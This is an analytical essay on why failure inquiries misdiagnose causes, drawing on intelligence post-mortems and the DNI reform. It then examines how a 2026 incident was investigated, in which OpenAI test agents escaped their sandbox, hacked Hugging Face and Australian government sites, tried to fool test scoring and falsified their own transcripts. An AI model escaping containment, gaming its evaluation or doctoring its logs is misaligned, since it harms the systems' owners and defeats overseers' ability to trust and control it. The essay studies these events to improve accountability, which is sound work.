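The political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote a post-mortem for the CIA on its failure to foresee the Iranian revolution, thought a similar criticism applied to most inquiries. His *Why Postmortems Fail* (2022) argues that inquiries study failures and ignore successes, so they can't tell whether the faults they find were also present when things went well. It also argues that they treat a plausible account of what happened as proven, and judge how well people made a decision by how it turned out.

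Jervis (2017) had already applied some of these criticisms to the Chilcot Inquiry in *The mother of all post-mortems*. Chilcot's report insisted that its criticisms did not depend on hindsight. Jervis replied that the whole exercise depended on it, since Britain held the inquiry only because people widely agreed that the war had been unnecessary and had failed. People would have judged exactly the same work by analysts and planners less harshly if events had turned out differently. If Saddam Hussein had turned out to have active weapons programmes, few people would have cared that intelligence analysts had been too certain or had trusted weak sources. If Iraqis had managed a peaceful transition, the lack of planning for the occupation would not have looked like a major failure.

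Jervis also applied the criticism to himself. He wondered why neither British nor American intelligence reconsidered its estimates in the last month before the invasion, when UN inspectors were getting Iraqi cooperation and finding nothing. He had concluded from studying the American side that by the end of 2002 analysts knew war was coming whatever they said, and so had stopped doing serious work on the question. He thought the same might have happened in Britain, but he declined to assert it because the claim that Iraq had the weapons had also been plausible, and it turned out to be false.

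### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why inquiries should also study successes. Suppose AI companies deploy models 1,000 times and 10 deployments end in a serious failure. An inquiry studies those 10 and finds that in 9 of them the model had tried to get around a restriction during testing. This looks damning, because the companies released those models despite a warning sign.

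The inquiry has not looked at the other 990 deployments, however. Suppose the same sign had appeared in 693 of them.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign in testing | 9 | 693 | 1.3% |
| No warning sign | 1 | 297 | 0.3% |
| All deployments | 10 | 990 | 1.0% |

Of the 702 deployments with the warning sign, 9 failed, or about 1.3%. A manager who saw the sign before release should have raised the estimated chance of failure only from 1% to 1.3%. If the sign had appeared in only 9 of the successes, half the deployments with the sign would have failed, and ignoring it would have been reckless. An inquiry that looked only at the 10 failures would find the sign in 9 of them in either case.

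Even in the first world the sign has some value, because deployments that show it fail almost four times as often as those that don't. Whether to act on it depends on how burdensome the response is. A rule against releasing any model with the sign would block 77 sound deployments for every failure it prevented, but an extra day of monitoring for each might well be worth the money. An inquiry can't weigh these options without data on the successes.

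Something similar happened at NASA before it lost the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle and many parts malfunctioned on every mission. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets and falling foam had struck the shuttle without causing a disaster. After a flight with damage, the next often had less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. The seals and the foam stood out as danger signals only after the accidents. "They ignored the warnings" is therefore a poor explanation, though NASA may still have been wrong to keep flying.

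Inquiries in other fields have also made confident judgments without saying what would justify them. *Judgments of predictability, preventability and causation of mental health homicides in England* examined official inquiries into killings between 2010 and 2023. The inquiries judged 17 of the homicides to have been predictable, but none made its standard of proof clear. They called seven of the 17 predictable but not preventable, without explaining the difference.

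Misdiagnosis may then lead to weak remedies. According to *Investigators are human too*, a paper on outcome bias in investigations of harm to patients, the overwhelming majority of recommendations made after serious incidents are weak. Most aim to change how individuals behave, through reminders, retraining or a rewritten policy, and leave things like equipment design unchanged, so a hospital can easily implement all of them without becoming any safer.

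Defenders of inquiries can reasonably reply to Jervis that investigators don't always need statistics. If documents show that an official received a warning and ignored it, the inquiry has established part of the cause directly. It needs comparisons to estimate how often officials ignore warnings and no harm follows, and so how much a new rule on handling warnings would help. Jervis's criticism therefore applies more strongly to an inquiry's recommendations than to its narrative.

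Jervis's criticism also supports improving inquiries rather than abolishing them. According to E-International Relations, he believed that more rigorous social science could overcome many analytical failures. He followed his own advice in his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, which examined the mistaken estimates that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He pointed out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had also believed Iraq had these weapons. Many people blamed political pressure for the mistaken estimates, but pressure from Bush or Blair can't explain the error those services made.

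Investigators should be able to compare failures with successes more easily in AI inquiries than in intelligence inquiries. A company may hold records of thousands of ordinary runs by the same model, and investigators might be able to re-run the model to test a suspected cause. The main obstacle may be terms of reference that confine investigators to the incident and so prevent them from examining runs that went well.

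### Failures that no reform can prevent

Even an inquiry that diagnosed a failure perfectly might not prevent the next one. In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. Evidence about an enemy's intentions is usually ambiguous, so analysts interpret it based on what they already believe, and leaders may ignore a warning that doesn't suit their plans.

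Betts also argued that a cure for one kind of error tends to encourage another. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms, and leaders stop listening. In the spring of 1973 Israel went on alert for an Egyptian attack that didn't come. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had thought war unlikely, and the episode strengthened his reputation. An inquiry at that point might sensibly have recommended that the army trust him more, but in October he gave the same advice and was wrong.

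Inquiries into different failures can recommend opposite changes. Pearl Harbor persuaded Americans that they needed a central agency to bring intelligence together. The Agranat Commission thought Israel had relied too heavily on a single agency's judgment, and wanted the foreign ministry and the Mossad to do more analysis of their own. Each remedy makes sense as a response to the failure that prompted it, but neither removes the risk of surprise. A team that reviewed the Iraq failure for the CIA wrote in 2004 that there were too many targets, and too many ways of attacking them, for even the best agencies to discover every threat.

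Zegart accepts that no system is free of failure. She quotes Betts's remark, made soon after 9/11, that "even the best intelligence systems will have big failures", and answers that the American agencies were nowhere near the best. Her answer seems right, since hospitals differ in how many surgical patients they lose even though some deaths are inevitable. But an inquiry into one disaster can rarely tell whether that disaster was inevitable, and few politicians would welcome a finding that it was.

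Betts ended his article by recommending, among other things, a "tolerance for disaster". Inquiries can apply this by asking how to limit the damage from the next failure as well as how to foresee it. For example, after an AI agent breaks out of a test, investigators might not be able to predict which agent will do so next. They could still recommend keeping passwords and internet connections out of the test environment, which would limit the damage whatever the next agent tried.

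### Was the Director of National Intelligence the wrong remedy?

The creation of the DNI is the leading American example of an inquiry's main proposal becoming law, so it is also the best test of the charge that inquiries misdiagnose failures. The dispute is partly about how the CIA handled Khalid al-Mihdhar. In January 2000 the agency watched him and other al-Qaeda members meet in Malaysia and learned that he had a US visa, but it did not have him put on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001. He was already in the country by then, and 19 days later he helped crash a plane into the Pentagon.

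Zegart attributes the delay to the CIA's organisation. For forty years the agency had little reason to keep foreign terrorists out of the United States, so it had no formal training or settled process for watch-listing. Paul Pillar, deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center in the late 1990s, disagrees in *Unintelligent Design* (The National Interest, 2010). He says adequate procedures existed and a new director would not have helped, because officers either applied the procedures carelessly or were so swamped with information that they missed a signal whose importance became clear only later.

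Jervis's method could help settle this disagreement. Pillar is right if CIA officers usually put such people on the watch list and slipped up once, and Zegart is right if they seldom did. The CIA's inspector general found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one of the cables about the travels of al-Mihdhar and a companion in early 2000, and none of them made sure the names reached the list. So many people are unlikely to have made the same careless mistake independently, which favours Zegart. But her explanation doesn't obviously support creating a DNI either, since training and a clear rule inside the CIA might have been enough.

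Pillar's larger complaint is that the commission's proposal can't have come from what investigators learned about the plot, because it was decades old. He thinks it appealed to politicians because it was available and highly visible, and because it let Congress show the public that it had acted. He adds that the simplest way to strengthen central control would have been to give more power to the existing head of intelligence, who also ran the CIA, but Congress would not do this because it would have looked like rewarding the agency that people blamed.

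Tama and Pillar agree on many of the facts but draw opposite conclusions. Tama admires how the commissioners got their proposals adopted. Pillar thinks they put party unity and good relations with victims' families ahead of accuracy, and that an election campaign was the worst possible time to examine a complicated plan. Both can be right, because what helps a proposal pass may not make it a better proposal.

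Other critics made similar points. The federal judge Richard Posner wrote the first full-length study of the reforms. According to the Hoover Institution's summary, he argued that the commission's analysis was superficial, exaggerated the benefits of centralisation, and neglected research on surprise attacks and the experience of other countries. Pillar exaggerates when he says that hardly anyone apart from Posner questioned the report. Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, an opinion piece published while Congress was considering the plan, praised the report as one of the best of its kind but warned that it might be weakest on intelligence reform.

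The post can reasonably be defended as a response to a problem much older than 9/11. Neary notes that an official study found as early as 1949 that one person could not effectively run the CIA and also manage the other agencies, and study after study repeated the point. On this view, Congress was right to create the post but gave it too little power. Section 1018 of the 2004 Act required that the new arrangements not "abrogate the statutory responsibilities" of the heads of existing departments. Agencies that disliked one of the DNI's initiatives could claim that it broke this rule and have their lawyers argue the case. The White House took almost three years to limit such claims to cabinet secretaries. Some CIA lawyers even argued that their agency did not answer to the DNI.

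The new office also caused some of its own problems. Neary criticises its early leaders for never clearly explaining its purpose. The office moved from the CIA's campus in Virginia to an air force base across the river, and at least a tenth of its staff left because they didn't want the commute.

Pillar would not accept that more power is the answer. Many intelligence units serve a particular department, such as State or Defense, whose secretary will always insist on controlling them. More central control could also suppress disagreement among analysts, and such suppression was a large part of the problem over Iraq. He points out that when a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit in December 2009, critics again said that agencies had failed to connect the dots, this time mostly blaming the DNI and the National Counterterrorism Center.

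Neither side has decisive evidence. One near miss can't show that the new system was worse than the old one, for the reasons Jervis gives, and nobody can observe how a stronger DNI would have performed. Both men also had a stake in the dispute, because Pillar had served in the agency that the reform demoted and Neary in the office it created. But the critics seem to be right that the commission never showed how its main proposal would have changed the outcome in cases like al-Mihdhar's. An AI inquiry could require itself to state, for each recommendation, at what point in the incident the change would have made a difference and what evidence supports that.

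Despite his criticisms, Pillar's advice in 2010 was to "do nothing—for now". Every reorganisation disrupts the agencies' work, and he saw no reason to expect the next one to be better designed.

### The office in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has not followed this advice. In August 2025 then-director Tulsi Gabbard announced a plan to cut the office's staff by more than 40%. In June 2026 President Trump said he wanted a new acting director, Bill Pulte, to start shrinking it further. He told the *Wall Street Journal* he might want to close it, according to CBS News' *Trump says he wants Bill Pulte to "start the process" of shrinking intelligence office* (2026).

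Pulte took over that month, and members of both parties questioned his qualifications (Reed, *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications*, 2026). Two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, warned him not to use a temporary appointment to make lasting changes to the staff (DiMolfetta, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*, 2026). Unnamed sources told ABC News that within days he had begun firing people (*Trump's acting director of national intelligence begins firings at agency, sources say*, 2026). On 28 July the Senate confirmed a permanent director, Jay Clayton, on a party-line vote. Roll Call described the office he inherited as "hit by job cuts and surveillance debates" (*Jay Clayton confirmed as director of national intelligence*, 2026).

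These cuts suggest that passing the ten-year mark is weaker evidence of durability than it seems, since the DNI passed it and was in serious trouble about a decade later. Only Congress can abolish the post, because it exists by law, but a president who dislikes the office can remove much of its staff without changing the law. The cuts don't prove that Pillar was right about 2004, because a president can have many reasons for wanting a smaller intelligence office.

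## How the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident was investigated

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Eight days later it agreed to let three outside researchers investigate: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. This was the first outside investigation of a serious AI deployment failure, and OpenAI set most of the terms.

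### The terms

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could publish the terms of their work, so METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes them in detail. The team had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test's design contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier.

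OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Both reasons are sensible, but the period leaves out warning signs that OpenAI staff saw in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The terms also excluded how the models had learned this behaviour in training, whether the agents had attacked other targets, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the quality of its own investigation and remedies. Of Jason Beer's three questions for an inquiry, the team could address what happened and part of why, but not who was responsible or how to prevent a repeat.

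The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two days. They talked to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run and its written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They also could not run the unreleased model that powered about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had blocked access to the model after the incident, including for its own researchers. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the team could not test a suspected cause by re-running the model.

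METR took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and the team spent about $400,000 worth on the analysis.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the scope and terms. It let the researchers quote word for word 30 of the more than 100 extracts of the agents' reasoning in the private version. The researchers also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI had a broader right to cut passages than Thatcher had over the Franks report, and it made many of its cuts to protect intellectual property. The researchers won one useful safeguard, a statement at the start of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so.

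### How fuller data changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the team about 80 transcripts it had selected, and later about 200 more. The full set of the agents' messages arrived late on the last day. The researchers couldn't tell how much they were missing, so on 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be confident. They also offered to publish without it, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the data would take substantial time to assemble.

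During the second visit, the researchers found a way to estimate how much relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. Only three of the agents that had written those 15 messages appeared in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the researchers had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search that they could check. The researchers estimated that they now had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

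The extra data helped the team correct some mistakes. They had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project stage, but it was the name of an agent assigning work to hundreds of others. They also discovered that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search had missed. According to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026), Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the team's understanding of what had happened and what the agents wanted "shifted greatly" on the last visit.

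If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published account would have been candid about its gaps but probably wrong on important points. OpenAI deserves some credit for confirming the problem and choosing to fix it, which the terms did not require. The sampling test takes little effort, and other AI inquiries could use it wherever two sets of records should match.

### Using AI to read the records

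Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read in six days. So the team used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, to search the transcripts, summarise them and pick out extracts for the researchers to check. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident had also run on Sol.

METR reports several errors by its analysis agents. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of a plainly deceptive act against Hugging Face didn't make clear that the act was deceptive. The researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made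 the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because the agent being studied had approval from the other agents.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the team could absorb. The team ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, but had no time to read or use much of the analysis from three of the searches. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", from "slop", slang for low-quality AI output.

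The researchers didn't notice Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Ordinary errors seem more likely. An inquiry could probably catch more of these errors by having another company's model repeat the analysis, if the company under investigation allowed the transcripts to leave its servers. More time would also help, since the researchers thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes.

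### Was it a good precedent?

METR says the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and had staff answer their questions during a very busy period. OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis and that it is sharing what it learned to help the rest of the industry.

The results partly support this. The outside researchers published on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended, much faster than even the Agranat Commission. They also disagreed with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The researchers found that the agents already had a way to generate answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. If the researchers are right, hiding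 the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack. An internal review alone would have left OpenAI's explanation unchallenged.

METR admits in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says these concerns affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell which passages were affected. The Butler Review also relied on cooperation, but it disbanded after reporting, so it didn't depend on future invitations.

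Jackson and Ford praise the researchers and accept that OpenAI may have had good reasons for some of the limits, but they object that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Cotra largely agrees. She wrote when the report came out that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer data or bring in investigators. Her position is compatible with METR's praise, because OpenAI could behave well by the standards of an inadequate voluntary system.

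Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think the investigators asked the wrong questions. As part of a wider argument against "rogue agent" language, they warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour instead of managers' decisions "risk building the company's defense for it". By their count, 64 days passed between the first warning sign that OpenAI staff noticed and the day the company shut down the last active copy of the model. None of the seven questions was about why staff let the tests continue during that time. This omission matters more because the August investigation had no second outside team to examine management while METR examined the models.

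### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own account on the same day. OpenAI's technical report covers a much longer period, from April to the end of July, and reveals several missed opportunities:

- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent communicating with others without permission and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
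- On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made some fixes, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- On 19 July another alert led to an investigation, and the next day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. Jervis's warning about hindsight applies most clearly to the alert on 27 June. An inquiry would need to know how many similar alerts had proved harmless before it could judge the staff who let that test continue. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its systems. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the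 agents' communications, but it mentions the resumption in one short sentence and does not say who approved it or why. An outside inquiry into management would probably have started with that decision.

OpenAI's analysis is better than the outside team's in one respect: OpenAI could compare the agents that joined in the unauthorised activity with agents that behaved well. The outside team could not easily do this because its transcripts came almost entirely from the roughly 1,200 agents that had joined in, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in when it let them reason for longer, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved.

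The two reports also appear to conflict about the reliability of the records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The outside researchers found falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs. But the researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so neither report resolves the difference.

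Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company gave the agents. She also found the report less technical than the account Hugging Face published a month earlier, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. The victim's records are valuable in a case like this because the company under investigation doesn't control them.

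OpenAI promises changes to its security, its monitoring, how it trains models to behave as intended, and how it responds to incidents. It says its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July. METR could not assess this claim under the terms. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate some of OpenAI's key findings, though it was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers.

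### Official investigations

Public bodies began their own investigations in the following months. They have stronger legal powers than METR had, but most are asking different questions.

| Body | Powers | Purpose | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate subcommittee | Can subpoena documents and witnesses | Establish what happened; consider whether developers should pay for damage | Sent OpenAI 16 questions; held a hearing on 30 September |
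| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can compel documents and testimony; cases can lead to civil penalties | Find unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers | Issued subpoenas on 14 October; planned to question executives |
| State attorneys general | Can issue subpoenas and sue | Enforce state law | California and Alabama issued subpoenas; Montana and Florida also investigating |
| European Commission | Can evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines | Enforce the EU's AI Act | Reportedly preparing formal investigations |
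| Australian parliamentary committee | Can call witnesses, but would struggle to compel those overseas | Examine AI policy, including breaches of government websites | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 October |

The Senate investigation began with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, gave the company until 1 October to reply and said it had been reckless to continue testing after staff detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). OpenAI had itself disclosed two weeks earlier that it continued testing. Hawley said Altman declined an invitation to the hearing, so METR's president, Chris Painter, described the incident instead (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats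 From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). The senators therefore got much of their account from METR, which had worked under OpenAI's terms.

The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic are each more than 50 pages long. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reports that they ask for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. These documents could show who decided what between May and July, a question METR's terms did not cover. But the FTC is gathering evidence for possible litigation over harm to consumers. It has no duty to explain the incident to the public and could close the case without publishing its findings.

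The FTC's investigation also includes METR, as the title *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) indicates. Companies may hesitate to invite outside researchers if a law enforcement agency can obtain the researchers' notes. The effect might be small, however, because the agency can demand the same records directly from the company.

The states acted first, when 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). OpenAI had disclosed the incident 13 days earlier, and a careless company could have lost logs in that time. OpenAI says it had already begun preserving material, and that by late July it had shut down the models involved and restricted access to them. Subpoenas don't guarantee quick access to evidence. Alabama's was still unresolved in mid-September, when the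 state's side complained that OpenAI had not handed over everything the state wanted (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*).

The European Commission has the most direct powers over the models. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now inspect general-purpose models, block them from the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's. If they are right, the Commission may not be able to use these powers on the incidents that prompted the investigations.

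### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs the portal until September, when it sent an email. By October the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed non-public data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

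OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer questions from the parliamentary committee on AI. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned to notify victims even with only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

METR's researchers could have answered all seven of their questions perfectly without learning about the Medicare case, because the investigation's terms excluded other targets and the question of whether the Hugging Face incident was part of a wider pattern. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. It was also spending more than $500,000 a day using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents.

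Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no further cases in Australia, and Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company had looked for breaches of Australian government systems and found none. The committee had little way to check either answer, because the companies had investigated themselves. The Australian government was conducting its own review of the Medicare breach, examining whether OpenAI had broken the law, and considering whether to make companies report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a reporting requirement.

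## Competing proposals for investigating AI failures

None of the public bodies investigating OpenAI's agents exists mainly to find out why such incidents happen and explain them to the public. To fill that gap, people have proposed four designs: a permanent investigation board, a one-off commission, outside experts invited by the company, and mandatory reports to a regulator that can then investigate.

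### A standing investigation board

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. In a *Guardian* article that Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length, they argued that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's conduct. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would investigate only incidents that met clear triggers, and would keep to the incident in question. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies didn't face several investigations of the same event.

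After a major plane crash, an NTSB investigator-in-charge leads a "go team" of on-call specialists to the site, often within hours. Each specialist takes one subject, such as the engines, the weather or the crew's performance. The flight recorders go to the board's laboratory in Washington. The board also asks the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union to take part, because they know the aircraft best. These "parties" supply engineers who help gather facts. They can't send lawyers or insurers or take part in the board's analysis, but they may submit proposed findings.

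After about 30 days the board publishes a preliminary report, which gives facts without conclusions. Investigators then spend months running tests and interviewing witnesses, and they sometimes hold a public hearing. When the staff have drafted a final report, the board's members meet in public to vote on the findings, the recommendations and the "probable cause", a short statement of why the accident happened. The process usually takes one to two years. The board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but it tracks the responses. The law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

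In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. About a month later, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that the plane appeared to have left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Boeing was a party to the investigation, but the board cut off its access to investigative information after it gave journalists details that the board had not released. In June 2025 the board's members voted that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. They also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates Boeing, for ineffective oversight.

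The NTSB's investigation is a good argument for a standing board. The NTSB used a powerful company's engineers and still reached a conclusion about that company's management, and the company had no say over the scope. METR's team could not have done the same at OpenAI under its terms.

Aviation accidents are easier to investigate than AI failures in some ways, though. Airliners carry standard recorders, and the NTSB has studied thousands of accidents in machines that change slowly. (Even so, the Alaska Airlines cockpit recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the accident because nobody stopped it in time.) An AI company may well replace a model before a 17-month investigation ends, so an AI board would have to put more of its effort into preliminary reports. It would also have to turn down most cases, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to notify.

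The United States has already tried a board of this kind for cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, on President Biden's orders. Its members were government officials and security experts from private companies, who kept their regular jobs. The board completed three reviews, the last of which criticised Microsoft's security culture after Chinese hackers had read American officials' email. The board could not compel evidence, so it depended on companies to volunteer it. In 2023 the department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did neither.

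In January 2025, within days of President Trump's return to office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, and never finished. By July 2026 nobody had revived it. The Microsoft review suggests that an NTSB-style body can produce useful findings about computer systems without subpoenas, at least when the company cooperates. But a single departmental memo was enough to close the board, which is a strong reason to create any successor by law.

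One bill in Congress would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed it in September 2026, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The president would appoint the board's five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would also study near misses and gaps in federal regulation, but would not assign legal fault.

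A bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board followed in November, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026). Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Support from both parties probably gives this bill a better chance of passing than Markey's.

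It is hard to define which incidents should trigger an investigation. Markey's board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is not a federal system, and lawyers could argue about whether it is critical infrastructure, so the best-known incident of the year might fall outside the board's main remit. Arnold and Llerena's rule that investigators keep to the incident could also rule out the comparison with successes that Jervis wanted. It might be better to limit what the board can investigate but let it request comparison data from outside the incident.

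Some members of Congress doubt that a new body is necessary. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that Republicans at a House hearing on 2 December 2026 complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, also describes members suggesting that existing legislation may be enough. They could be right about punishment, since the FTC and the state attorneys general have strong powers. But an enforcement agency looks for violations, and many of the most useful questions about an incident, such as why the agents cooperated with each other, may have nothing to do with whether anyone broke the law.

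### A one-off commission

Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, wants Congress to create a bipartisan commission on AI risk. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, would give it six months to produce an initial report, so that the new Congress could start on legislation in spring 2027. Its members would include leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of public-interest groups and companies, including AI developers. They would answer four questions:

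- What is the federal government's role, and which capabilities does it urgently need to build?
- What are the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should information about risks pass between developers, government agencies and allies?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

Her commission would help Congress write law and would not investigate any particular event. It might recommend rules on when a company must stop testing a model, but it would not need to find out who at OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July. A coalition of AI policy, safety and research leaders asked the Trump administration to open an investigation, which would be closer to the intelligence inquiries. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that the coalition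 wanted independent auditors to help determine how the Hugging Face breach occurred and assess the existing safeguards.

Baird argues that a commission can build agreement quickly when government was designed for a different world. She points to the period after the Cold War, when some in Congress argued that the CIA had lost its purpose. The Aspin–Brown Commission recommended keeping the intelligence agencies and turning them towards new threats such as international terrorism. She also cites the 9/11 Commission and a task force set up in April 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which she then ran. Within six months, the task force had a plan for how agencies could share information while protecting civil liberties. Baird says agencies had begun to follow the plan before the 9/11 Commission took up its ideas and Congress made them law.

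Aspin–Brown is a weak precedent. It reported in 1996, during the decade in which Zegart found that most such recommendations led to nothing, and its influence score was below the median in Tama's study. The 9/11 Commission is a better precedent, but it took about 20 months and could support its proposals with a detailed account of a specific disaster. Baird would include serving congressional leaders, who have more to gain from dissent than the 9/11 commissioners did, and would give them much less time to build trust. Her four questions are also much broader than the narrow mandate that Tama's findings support.

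Congress has created an AI commission before, though Baird does not mention it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021, and Congress turned a number of its proposals into law. But the commission focused on helping America compete with China, and several of its members worked for technology companies that could benefit from government spending on AI. Such conflicts of interest would be more serious on a commission on AI risk that gave seats to developers, because it would be deciding how to regulate them.

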